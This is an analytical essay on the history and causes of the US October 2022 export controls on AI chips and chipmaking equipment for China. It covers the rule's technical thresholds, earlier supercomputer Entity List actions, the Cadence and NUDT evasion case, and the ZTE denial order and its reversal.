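# Would US controls on AI chips for China have come anyway? The trade and security record before October 2022

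## What did the United States ban in October 2022, and what would it mean for the ban to have come anyway?

On October 7, 2022, the United States cut China off from the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from much of the machinery for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with civilian and military uses, issued the restrictions in a single rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS gave mainly military reasons. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to speed up military decisions, and also to watch its own citizens.

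By then, Washington had spent several years restricting particular Chinese companies, above all the telecommunications firm Huawei, and people who know the record disagree about how much of the October rule was new. BIS's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, presented the rule as building on earlier policies and on actions against single companies. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, described it as a landmark in US–China relations and a reversal of decades of mostly hands-off chip policy. Something like the rule was probably coming whoever held office if BIS was right, but it may have depended on a few people and a particular moment if CSIS was right.

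### AI chips and the companies behind them

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Such chips gain speed and efficiency on AI calculations at the expense of other calculations, according to *AI Chips*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hanna Dohmen of CSET told the Associated Press that there is no fully agreed definition of an AI chip, which complicates writing laws about them.

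Most AI chips on the market are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images. They suit AI because they do many calculations at once. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, gives the American company Nvidia an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market, not counting Google's AI chips, which Google rents out but does not sell. CSIS cites an estimate of 95 percent for China alone. Large models need many of these chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and reportedly used 25,000 of the later A100 model for GPT-4. Because the work is spread over so many chips, the speed at which they pass data to one another matters as well as the speed of each chip.

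Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies manufacture them in fabrication plants, or fabs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. When the rule came out, the United States made only 12 percent of the world's chips and none of the most advanced (*The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, *American Journal of International Law*). It was stronger in other parts of the supply chain. The three leading suppliers of chip design software are all headquartered there. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply 90 percent of the equipment for making advanced chips, according to *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), the most advanced way of printing circuits.

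Engineers call each generation of chip manufacturing a node and name it in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. China could make chips at the older nodes, but it depended entirely on foreign equipment to make advanced chips.

### How American export controls work

American export controls usually take the form of license requirements. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods, software and know-how, with a technical description and a reason for control for each entry. An exporter looks up the product and the destination, and applies to BIS if that combination requires a license. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application, and a department that disagrees with the decision can appeal it, ultimately to the president.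 BIS also announces in advance how it will treat each class of application, and under a presumption of denial it will normally refuse. The October 2022 rule formally banned very little, but it required licenses that BIS had said it would not ordinarily grant, so in practice, as CSIS observed at the time, its effect was a ban.

A list-based control applies to a type of product and a destination country, whoever the buyer is. An end-user control applies to a named buyer, or to a kind of buyer such as a military, and can cover goods that are not on the control list. An end-use control applies to a purpose, such as building missiles. The best-known tool for named buyers is the Entity List, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of foreign organizations that cannot receive US-controlled goods without a license. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote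 and removes them only by unanimous vote. BIS reviews license applications for most of these organizations with a presumption of denial, although American companies may still deal with them in goods and services outside the export rules, according to the BIS *Entity List FAQs* (2025).

An end-user control leaves ordinary trade alone, but it works only if the seller knows who the real buyer is. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution. According to CSIS, the university kept building leading supercomputers with Xeons because shell companies bought them on its behalf. A list-based control for a whole country doesn't require the seller to know who the buyer is, but it also blocks sales to every harmless customer and sets a fixed technical limit that engineers can design around.

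Either kind has a further gap when the goods never enter the United States. A GPU shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Shanghai is not an American export in the everyday sense. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by putting goods made abroad under US control when their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Rasser and Wolf point out that every chip factory in the world uses at least some American machines, so the rule lets the US government claim authority over practically any advanced chip anywhere. BIS had used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and in October 2022 it wrote two new versions and widened an existing one.

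### The October 2022 rule in four parts

CSIS divides the rule into four "chokeholds", on chips, design software, equipment and the components of equipment, while Rasser and Wolf divide it into five parts. To judge what would have happened anyway, it is more useful to group the measures by who and what they applied to, because that determines which earlier policy to compare each one with. The resulting groups are a China-wide limit on AI chips, controls on supercomputers and 28 named organizations, controls on chipmaking equipment, and limits on help from Americans.

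BIS wrote two thresholds into the control list and covered any chip that met both, so it did not have to define an AI chip. The first is a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second is a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, excluding traffic with the chip's working memory.

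Nvidia's A100 shows how the test works. NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet* gives it 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

624 × 8 = 4,992,

which is 4 percent over the limit. The multiplication is there because chips handle short numbers faster than long ones. At 16 bits the A100 manages 312 trillion operations a second and at 4 bits 1,248 trillion, and both figures lead back to 4,992, so the choice of number length makes no difference to the result. (The datasheet also has speeds twice as high for data in which many of the numbers are zero. BIS told exporters to ignore those.) As for the second condition, the A100's link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. With margins that thin, it is hard to see the limit as anything other than a line drawn just under the A100.

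The test includes link speed so that it covers fewer chips. Chips for games consoles can be very fast at parallel arithmetic, but nobody builds them to work together by the thousand, and CSIS interprets the link-speed condition as a way to exempt them. Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be banned, Nvidia made a version of the A100 for China, the A800, with the link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and did the same to the H100 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek used the slowed H100 for its language model. BIS extended the controls to both modified chips in 2023.

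**Supercomputers and 28 named organizations.** BIS also required a license for a range of goods, including chips, if the exporter knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can do 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second (100 petaflops), or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a cube 35 feet on a side. Reaching 100 petaflops takes a little over 5,000 A100s at the highest 64-bit speed in Nvidia's datasheet.

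The same part of the rule also targeted 28 Chinese organizations that BIS had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. They include the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centers, the chip designer Phytium and the surveillance companies SenseTime and Megvii. Sending them American goods already required a license. BIS now extended controls to goods made elsewhere by applying the foreign direct product rule to the 28. It reasoned that many supercomputer parts depend on American technology but are made abroad.

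**Chipmaking equipment.** Here BIS used a list and an end-use control together. It listed certain advanced machines, among them some that lay down extremely thin layers of metal, and required a license to send them anywhere in China. It then required a license for any item at all under US export rules, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it was for making chips at a Chinese plant that had passed one of these thresholds:

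- for logic chips, the kind that calculate, the 16 or 14 nm node or newer with three-dimensional transistors;
- for DRAM, a computer's working memory, 18 nm or less;
- for NAND flash, which stores data, 128 layers or more.

BIS would presume to deny licenses for Chinese-owned plants and decide case by case for plants owned by multinationals. A related control covered parts that China could use to build its own chipmaking machines. The thresholds covered factories that were already running. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had only reached mass production at 14 nm that year, eight years after Intel, and CSIS judged that the US government meant to put the production line out of business. It was uncertain how far the United States could do this alone. Rasser and Wolf estimated that Japanese and Dutch companies could supply substitutes for some of the American machines within months.

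**Help from US persons.** Export law already required Americans to get a license before assisting foreign nuclear, missile or chemical weapons programs, though in general only if they knew they were doing so. BIS now gave notice that helping a Chinese plant make advanced chips could count as such assistance. It argued that under military-civil fusion, China's policy of making commercial technology available to its armed forces, an outsider could not tell what a given chip was for. An American engineer now needed a license to service even a foreign machine that US export rules did not otherwise cover, if the work helped such a plant produce advanced chips. Rasser and Wolf expected this measure to do more damage than its length suggested, because chipmaking machines are prone to problems and the factories relied on outside specialists to keep them running.

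The parts took effect on different days, and BIS expected very different numbers of license applications from them.

| Part of the rule | Kind of control | In force from | Extra applications a year, as BIS estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip limit | List-based, all of China | October 21, 2022 | 1,600 |
| Supercomputers and 28 organizations | End-use and end-user | October 21, 2022 | 5 (supercomputers only) |
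| Chipmaking equipment | List-based and end-use | October 7, 2022 | 75 |
| Help from US persons | On the conduct of Americans | October 12, 2022 | 5 |

By these figures, the AI chip limit affected far more ordinary commerce than any other part of the October controls. It also became public early. At the end of August, BIS sent letters to Nvidia and its American rival AMD restricting their sales of high-end chips to China, and the companies' disclosures puzzled investors and analysts for a month.

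### From a few generations ahead to the largest possible lead

Three weeks before the rule came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind it in a speech at a technology summit (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had until then followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He argued that this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

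The two aims lead to different kinds of rule. Under a sliding scale, China may buy better chips as the best American chips improve. The A100 would have been banned when it was new, then allowed once the H100 and its successors were on the market. Under a fixed limit of 4,800, the gap between what China can buy and what everyone else can buy grows with each new chip.

It is harder to tell how firm the old policy had been. Rasser and Wolf describe it as an unwritten strategy for goods that the United States and its partners had jointly agreed to control. CSIS describes it as a lead of two process nodes. In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan recalled an attitude more than a policy: American officials had assumed for decades that China was running the same race a few steps behind, and that their own lead would last.

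Sullivan also left the means open in the speech, naming no AI chip and no threshold. A government that wanted the largest possible lead in chips could have restricted only chipmaking equipment, which would have held back China's factories while Nvidia kept selling there. Sullivan did cite the technology restrictions that the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia earlier in 2022 as proof that export controls could weaken an adversary over time. That experience was only months old, and it might also be missing from a history without the October rule.

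### What "anyway" could mean

Whether the ban would have come anyway depends on which of its causes we imagine removing. A baseline here is what US policy would probably have been if one stated cause had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. The October rule might have been exactly the same without the chip shortage of 2020–21, but perhaps not without the particular officials who pressed for it. Calling the rule "inevitable" is therefore unclear unless we also say which cause is missing.

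Imagining the history without a person is harder than imagining it without an event, because someone else would have held that person's job. If an official who favored the AI chip limit had never joined the government, the baseline would depend on what the replacement wanted. Two causes may also each have been enough alone. If we removed only one, the rule would still appear, so both would look irrelevant even though at least one was needed.

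The ban could have "come anyway" in at least three ways. The United States might have issued the same rule at about the same time. It might instead have issued a weaker one. For AI chips, that could have meant requiring a license only for buyers with military ties, setting a threshold too high to cover the A100, or leaving out the foreign direct product rule, so that any foreign competitor able to build a comparable chip could still sell it in China. Or it might have issued the same rule later. Chinese companies, expecting tighter controls, were already buying chipmaking equipment far beyond their normal needs, so a delay would have given them time to put more machines in place.

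These outcomes can differ from one part of the rule to the next. If, without some cause, BIS had still tightened restrictions on the 28 organizations in 2022 but had not limited AI chips for all of China until 2024, then the first part would have happened anyway and the second would have come two years later. Continuity seems strongest for the 28 organizations, since BIS had already listed all of them. The AI chip limit looks like the sharpest departure. The Congressional Research Service describes the first Trump administration as having worked mostly through restrictions on particular companies, and under Biden the emphasis moved to whole technologies and the whole country.

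BIS's own claim of continuity needs some care for the same reason. Its press release cites, among earlier steps, company-specific restrictions on chips for AI "in recent months". These are probably the August letters to Nvidia and AMD. If so, they were an early part of the October decision and aren't evidence of what would have happened without it. Evidence for a baseline has to come from choices that officials made before they had settled on the rule, or for reasons unrelated to it.

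## Which computing chips was China already denied?

Until August 2022, China could buy practically any commercial processor that an American company sold. The United States refused it only chips made for military use, complete computers above a certain speed and, from 2014, American chips for a short but growing list of supercomputing centers and their suppliers. These supercomputing restrictions are the closest precedent for the AI chip limit, because supercomputers and AI data centers are built in much the same way, from thousands of fast processors wired together.

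### Fast computers and the two-generation lead

Some of the bans were decades old. According to Rasser and Wolf, the United States had long refused to export to China anything designed or modified for weapons, other military equipment or satellites. It also refused to export ordinary goods if it knew they would end up in a weapon. Neither rule blocked the sale of a standard commercial chip to a buyer who said it was for weather forecasting.

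The United States restricted computer exports by speed. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, explained in 2002 that computers above a threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, needed a license for export to countries such as China, India and Russia, and that presidents changed the threshold from time to time as technology advanced. Michael Hayden, who took over the National Security Agency in 1999, had favored looser limits. The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015) quotes an article in which Hayden recalled concluding that a healthy American computer industry mattered more than a speed advantage over any particular country.

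In practice, China could also get around the limit by buying ordinary processors by the thousand and assembling them into supercomputers itself. Rasser and Wolf put the limit at 29 weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second, and the weighting adjusts for the type of processor). eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reports that China's Tianhe-2 had led the world ranking of supercomputers since June 2013. The machine reached a peak of 54,000 teraflops on Intel chips, which is hundreds of times the limit even after weighting.

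The US practice of keeping China a few generations behind was separate and concerned chipmaking equipment more than chips. The best evidence of how firm it was comes from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), which found that the United States aimed to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art. The regulations did not mention such a goal, and the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all denied having one. But the under secretary for export administration had described the practice in March 2001 and confirmed it to GAO after leaving office, and Commerce's own comments on GAO's draft mentioned a two-generation limit for certain exports.

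The practice wasn't working well either. GAO found that China had narrowed the gap from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less, and that its best commercial plants were only one generation behind. The United States approved most applications to export chipmaking equipment to China. Since 1987, the government had not completed any study of whether China could buy the same machines elsewhere, and no other member of the 33-country Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, considered China's purchases a concern. The "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022 had therefore existed two decades earlier, but only as an unwritten practice that three departments disowned, so it seems weak evidence that strict controls were always coming.

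### The refusal to Intel

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain supercomputer projects of its Chinese customer Inspur. Intel applied, and the department refused, which stopped a planned expansion of the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. According to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*, the machine was due to double in size during 2015, to a peak of 110 petaflops, using the same Intel chips.

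The Xeon is a general-purpose processor for servers. The Xeon Phi was an accelerator, a chip built for parallel arithmetic like the A100, although Intel sold it mainly for scientific computing. The procedure also resembles the letters that BIS sent to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022, but those letters restricted sales to China as a whole, while Intel's restrictions covered only particular projects.

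On February 18, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the buyers on the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had used American processors and boards to build Tianhe-2 and the earlier Tianhe-1A, and the government believed that both machines served "nuclear explosive activities". Countries that no longer test nuclear weapons simulate them instead, which requires very fast computers. The listing covered all American suppliers and all goods under US export rules, so it affected Nvidia, whose GPUs were in Tianhe-1A.

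The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would still review applications to export to the four Chinese organizations case by case. In the same notice, it set a presumption of denial for seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that it accused of supporting militant groups. In 2015, then, the government did not plan to refuse exports by default even to a military university with a suspected role in nuclear weapons work. Kevin Wolf, who later defended the October 2022 rule with Rasser, signed the notice as assistant secretary.

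That April, The Register predicted that shell companies could easily buy Xeons on the open market and pass them on, and that the ban would push Beijing to spend more on its own processors. In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking using a Chinese chip, the SW26010. Verdict credits the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center with a major part in the chip's design. NUDT also designed an accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace the Xeon Phi in Tianhe-2, and by 2018 the upgraded machine had a peak of about 100 petaflops. Assuming the university would have finished the upgrade on its 2015 schedule, the refusal to Intel delayed it by about three years.

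### China's chip plan and the blocked purchases

Over the same years, American officials began to worry about China's chip industry as a whole. In 2014 the Chinese government announced a plan that, according to the Congressional Research Service, aimed to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. It also set up a national investment fund of roughly $20 billion to help pay for the plan. Made in China 2025, a broader industrial program, followed in May 2015 and set targets for replacing foreign technology. China used some of the money to look for foreign companies to buy.

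Two presidents from different parties stopped such purchases. In December 2016 Barack Obama prohibited a Chinese fund from acquiring the American business of Aixtron, a German company that makes machines for depositing thin layers of semiconductor material, and the entire acquisition collapsed. In September 2017 Donald Trump blocked the $1.3 billion sale of Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon maker of programmable chips, to an investment firm backed by Chinese state money. Both presidents objected to China owning the know-how, but China could still buy many of the products of such companies. GAO's 2002 report had shown a picture of German deposition equipment of Aixtron's type at a research institute in Beijing.

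In January 2017, between the two decisions, Obama's council of science advisers published *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors*. The advisers, who had worked with current and former chip executives, warned that Chinese industrial policy threatened American companies and national security. They mainly recommended that the United States innovate faster. They also wanted closer screening of investments and better coordination of export controls with allies, but they advised against reflexively opposing every Chinese advance and did not propose ending sales of advanced processors to China.

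Both parties came to see the threat differently in this period, which is decent evidence that a president of either would have become stricter. But the alarm was about China making chips and buying chip companies, and a ban on AI chips does nothing directly about either. It may even help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. If the 2014–17 worries led to any part of the October 2022 rule, it was the controls on chipmaking equipment.

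### How the university kept buying

CSIS calls the 2015 listing completely ineffective against indirect sales because shell companies bought Xeons for NUDT. In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) confirmed that the university had been buying goods under another name since 2015, at four addresses that were not on the list, but it did not confirm that the goods included Xeons. BIS added the name and the addresses to the list.

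The best-documented case concerns chip design tools. Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, is a leading supplier of the software and hardware that engineers use to design and test chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by supplying NUDT. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* dates the conspiracy from February 2015, the month NUDT was listed, to April 2021.

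The nominal buyer was the Central South CAD Center, a customer of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary since 2002. Cadence's database gave its address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, no such address exists, but there is a 54 Deya Road on the university's campus. BIS counted 56 illegal sales and loans to the center between September 2015 and September 2020, worth $45.3 million. The Justice Department counts at least 59 exports. Hardware sales made up nearly half of the $45.3 million, and loaned equipment, ready-made circuit designs and software made up the rest.

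Cadence's staff in China knew who the customer was. The company's export control officer had emailed colleagues about the listing on the day it took effect. Three months later the head of sales in China told staff to call the customer by its English initials and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Some employees installed equipment on the campus. In October 2019 one of them had a colleague recall an internal email and remove a mention of the People's Liberation Army. Cadence's salespeople in China, who earned commissions, hid the customer's connection to the university from compliance staff.

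Cadence's American lawyers found the link in September 2020, when a change in the rules on military buyers led them to check customers more thoroughly. They stopped the sales, but the company then agreed to transfer the center's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer with close ties to the same university, and kept supplying Phytium with software and designs until February 2021. BIS did not list the Central South CAD Center as an alias of NUDT until June 2022, a little over three months before the October rule.

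The guilty plea came too late to influence anyone in 2022, but BIS evidently knew about the alias by then, and officials may well have had it in mind while they worked on the rule.

### From supercomputers to the companies behind them

In June 2019, BIS extended the list from the university and its computing centers to companies that supplied such places. It added five organizations, including Sugon, a supercomputer maker that had publicly acknowledged having military customers, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's general staff. The other three were related chip companies, usually known together as Hygon, which BIS listed because of their ties to Sugon. Hygon designed server processors based on technology that AMD had licensed to its joint ventures in 2016, a year after the Intel refusal became public. The US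 government let that happen, which suggests it was not then determined to keep modern processor technology away from Chinese supercomputers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added seven more organizations in April 2021, the third month of the Biden administration. Four of them were national supercomputing centers, so all seven of China's national supercomputing centers were now on the list.

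| Listing | Organizations | BIS's main reason | License applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT and three national supercomputing centers | Suspected nuclear weapons work on the Tianhe computers | Case by case |
| June 2019 | Sugon, three Hygon companies, Wuxi Jiangnan Institute | Military customers, military ownership, or ties to Sugon | Presumption of denial |
| April 2021 | Four more national centers, Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics, the Shanghai chip design center | Support for the military, its modernization or weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

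BIS's reasons grew broader each time. In 2015 it cited two computers and one kind of weapon, but by 2021 supporting China's "destabilizing military modernization efforts" was reason enough. The 2019 notice also shows that NUDT itself was under a presumption of denial. These sixteen organizations make up more than half of the 28 that BIS singled out in October 2022.

The press explained the 2021 listing better than the notice did. That same week, in *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology*, Nakashima and Shih (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* that a supercomputer at a secretive military site in southwest China was simulating the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Phytium had designed the supercomputer's chips with American software, and a factory in Taiwan had made them. TSMC said it was not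 aware of any of its products being meant for military use, according to Taiwan News. The trade was legal and, according to the account carried by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), difficult to regulate because the same chips could go into a commercial data center or a military supercomputer.

Some evidence suggests that a lack of computing power constrained this research. Chen, in *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons*, reported that a leading scientist on China's hypersonic program had complained in a Chinese journal about a shortage of computing power, with a machine only a tenth as fast as its American counterpart. But the listed centers also did plenty of harmless work. The South China Morning Post's *China's blacklisted supercomputer organisations* mentions genome mapping, weather forecasting, energy exploration and video games, as well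 as AI.

### Do failed end-user controls lead to country-wide ones?

CSIS makes the fullest case that they do. The United States had long tried to keep advanced chips from China's military while selling them to everyone else in China. Military-civil fusion undermined that distinction, and attempts to block only the military buyers had produced weak results. CSIS therefore concludes that the only realistic way left to keep the chips from the military was to stop selling them to China altogether. If this is right, the October 2022 rule was a new way to pursue an old aim, and any president with that aim would likely have adopted a similar rule.

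I think the record supports the claim that the controls failed, but they failed in different ways. NUDT used a false name, a classic way to keep a seller from knowing the buyer, but Cadence's staff did know, and its lawyers found the problem once they looked. A rule for the whole country would have made the false name useless, but stricter checks by the company would also have worked, while disrupting trade far less. Phytium broke no rule by buying American design tools before April 2021, because BIS had not yet listed it. That does not apply to the tools it took over from the Central South center, which Cadence had exported illegally. The problem with Phytium's purchases was that BIS was slow to add companies to its list. CSIS notes that in October 2022 the list still did not include Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer whose customers included blacklisted suppliers of military supercomputers.

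Slow listing is a reason for a broader rule, especially if military-civil fusion means that another unlisted company can always take over. But it is about as good a reason to list companies faster, and BIS changed its listing procedures the same day it issued the October rule. BIS could also have extended the controls on listed buyers to more foreign-made goods, as it did for the 28 organizations.

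Washington has not always tightened controls when they failed. For the reasons Hayden gave, officials loosened the old limits on computer speed when faster machines made them hard to enforce. Whether the government widens or drops a leaking control depends on how much it thinks is at stake. Country-wide controls leak as well. Shell companies can buy chips in a third country instead of in China, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress have criticized Nvidia for not preventing this.

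There is another gap in the argument, which I find more serious. What leaked was a set of controls meant to keep processors out of computers for nuclear and hypersonic research. Such simulations rely heavily on 64-bit arithmetic. At its highest 64-bit speed the A100 does 19.5 trillion operations a second, so by the October rule's own formula it would score

19.5 × 64 = 1,248,

about a quarter of the limit of 4,800. The A100 exceeds the limit only because it is so much faster with the short numbers that AI uses. So the failures with NUDT and Phytium lead fairly naturally to the October rule's supercomputer provisions. To get from there to a threshold that catches the A100, officials also had to believe that AI itself was a military technology worth denying to a whole country, and nothing in the supercomputer listings says so.

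### Why seven years passed

The October rule came more than seven and a half years after the NUDT listing. That delay would be hard to explain if the failure of end-user controls were enough to produce a country-wide control. The Register predicted the use of shell companies within two months of the listing. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in March 2015, weeks after the listing. BIS had its own evidence of the university's false name by June 2019 at the latest, and responded by correcting the entry.

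The kind of chip involved is part of the explanation. In 2015 the main target was the Xeon, which ran in ordinary servers all over China. A country-wide ban would have hit banks, web companies and universities, and cost Intel an enormous market, to stop a handful of buyers. By 2022 the chips that mattered most for large AI systems formed a much smaller group, and BIS could separate them from most other processors by their combination of arithmetic speed and link speed. The kind of chip doesn't explain everything, since BIS could have drawn a line around accelerators like the Xeon Phi in 2015. But it had far less reason to do so before large AI models made such chips important outside scientific computing.

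The first attempt had also given an example to opponents who warned that export bans would only speed up Chinese chip development. Sixteen months after the listing, China had the world's fastest computer, TaihuLight, built with its own processors. That argument became weaker later, because Phytium's chips were designed in China but depended on American software and Taiwanese manufacturing. American controls could therefore still reach some Chinese designs. BIS first used this kind of dependence on a large scale against Huawei, in 2020.

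Finally, some of the causes were recent. To explain the timing of the controls, Rasser and Wolf point to press reports about China's nuclear arsenal and hypersonic weapons, and to the arrival of much more capable chips. Nvidia released the H100 in October 2022, and without new restrictions Chinese customers could have bought it too.

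## What did the ZTE and Fujian Jinhua cases teach Washington?

In 2018 the United States cut two commercial Chinese companies off from American goods. ZTE, which makes telecommunications equipment and phones, stopped its main operations within weeks. Fujian Jinhua, which was about to start making memory chips in volume, lost the engineers and machines it needed. The two cases showed American officials that export controls could do more damage than the earlier supercomputer listings, which had slowed Chinese projects without stopping the buyers. The ZTE case also showed that a president might give up a control to get a deal.

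### ZTE's first punishment

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017), ZTE conspired from 2010 to 2016 to build telephone networks in Iran with American equipment, in breach of the US embargo. ZTE also made 283 shipments of controlled goods to North Korea. BIS began investigating in 2012 and obtained two internal ZTE documents, one of which described how to use shell companies to send controlled goods on to Iran.

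On March 8, 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put ZTE and three related companies on the Entity List, with a policy of denying license applications (Jones Day, 2016). But 16 days later, BIS's *Temporary General License* (2016) restored the old rules for ZTE and its main subsidiary, on condition that they cooperated with the government. BIS extended the license until March 29, 2017, the day it took both companies off the list. ZTE spent more than a year on the Entity List but was subject to the restrictions for only the first 16 days, too short a time to show how it would manage without American parts.

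ZTE came off the list because it had agreed to plead guilty and pay about $1.19 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, $661 million of this was for BIS, $430 million for the Justice Department and $101 million for the Treasury. BIS suspended $300 million of its share during a seven-year probation, so ZTE paid $892 million. BIS also suspended a seven-year denial order, which it could activate if ZTE broke the terms.

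### The denial order of April 2018

A denial order is harsher than the Entity List's license requirement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) explains that such an order bars a company from taking any part in transactions under US export rules, and bars everyone else from dealing with the company in those transactions. BIS's head of export enforcement issues the order without the committee vote that an Entity List entry needs.

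ZTE lost its reprieve for falsely telling the US government in two letters that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees involved in the violations. It admitted that this was false when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for proof in February 2018. BIS found in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* that the company had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and had paid all but one of the relevant employees their 2016 bonuses. ZTE argued that it would have been irrational to lie about this and risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company", but BIS activated the order on April 15.

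ZTE was right about the danger. On May 9, 24 days later, the company, which had almost 75,000 employees, told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its major operating activities had ceased. Fortune (2018) reported that ZTE could not make its products without parts from suppliers such as Qualcomm and Intel, and that its stocks had run out. A scholar writing for Good Authority calls this kind of pressure "weaponized interdependence", the use of global supply networks to coerce.

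After the ZTE case, any administration knew it could stop a large Chinese company by withholding American parts. The case is weaker evidence that Washington wanted to do so as a matter of policy, because BIS was punishing ZTE for lying to it, and the Commerce Department said the order had nothing to do with trade disputes. But the severity of the penalty was partly a choice. Axios' *Trump's trade war* (2018) quotes Chris Johnson, a former CIA analyst, as saying that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had options ranging "from a handslap to breaking them as a company".

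### Trump's reversal

The ban lasted less than three months. The best-known account of how it ended is in the memoir of John Bolton, then national security adviser, as reported in Zheng's *John Bolton book reveals ‘Xi Jinping’s personal appeals to Donald Trump’*. Bolton wrote that Xi Jinping raised ZTE in a phone call on May 8 and Trump said he had told Ross to work something out. Xi replied that he would then owe Trump a favor, and Trump answered that he was doing it because of Xi.

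Bolton left the administration on bad terms, but Trump's public statements support the gist of his account. In one of his *Tweets of May 13, 2018*, Trump said that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business fast because of "too many jobs in China lost". The tweet surprised many in Trump's inner circle, and departments had not discussed it beforehand, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by WBUR (2018). Ross and the president's chief economic adviser insisted ZTE was an enforcement matter, separate from trade. The Alliance for American Manufacturing noted that Trump then contradicted them by linking ZTE to the trade negotiations and to his personal relationship with Xi. On May 16 Trump (2018) wrote, "Nothing has happened with ZTE except as it pertains to the larger trade deal".

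Axios cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments were close to a swap, in which ZTE would get relief and Beijing would remove tariffs on billions of dollars of American farm goods. The formal settlement, which BIS approved on June 8, was with ZTE alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) gives the new civil penalty as $1.761 billion, made up as follows:

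- $361 million that ZTE had already paid to BIS in 2017;
- $1 billion in new money;
- $400 million held in escrow, which BIS could take if ZTE broke the terms during a ten-year probation.

ZTE also replaced its board and senior leadership and accepted a compliance team chosen by BIS, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). BIS lifted the ban on July 13 and suspended a new ten-year denial order. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Ross said in an interview quoted in Fortune's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

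On paper, the settlement was a severe penalty for an export violation, but it was unusual because the president had asked for it as a favor to a foreign leader during trade talks. BIS had also eased the restrictions in 2016, but in return for ZTE's help with the investigation. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials see bargaining over export controls as contrary to the past American practice of rejecting Chinese attempts to negotiate on such terms. If they are right, the ZTE settlement was an early and very public exception, years before Trump traded away controls on chips.

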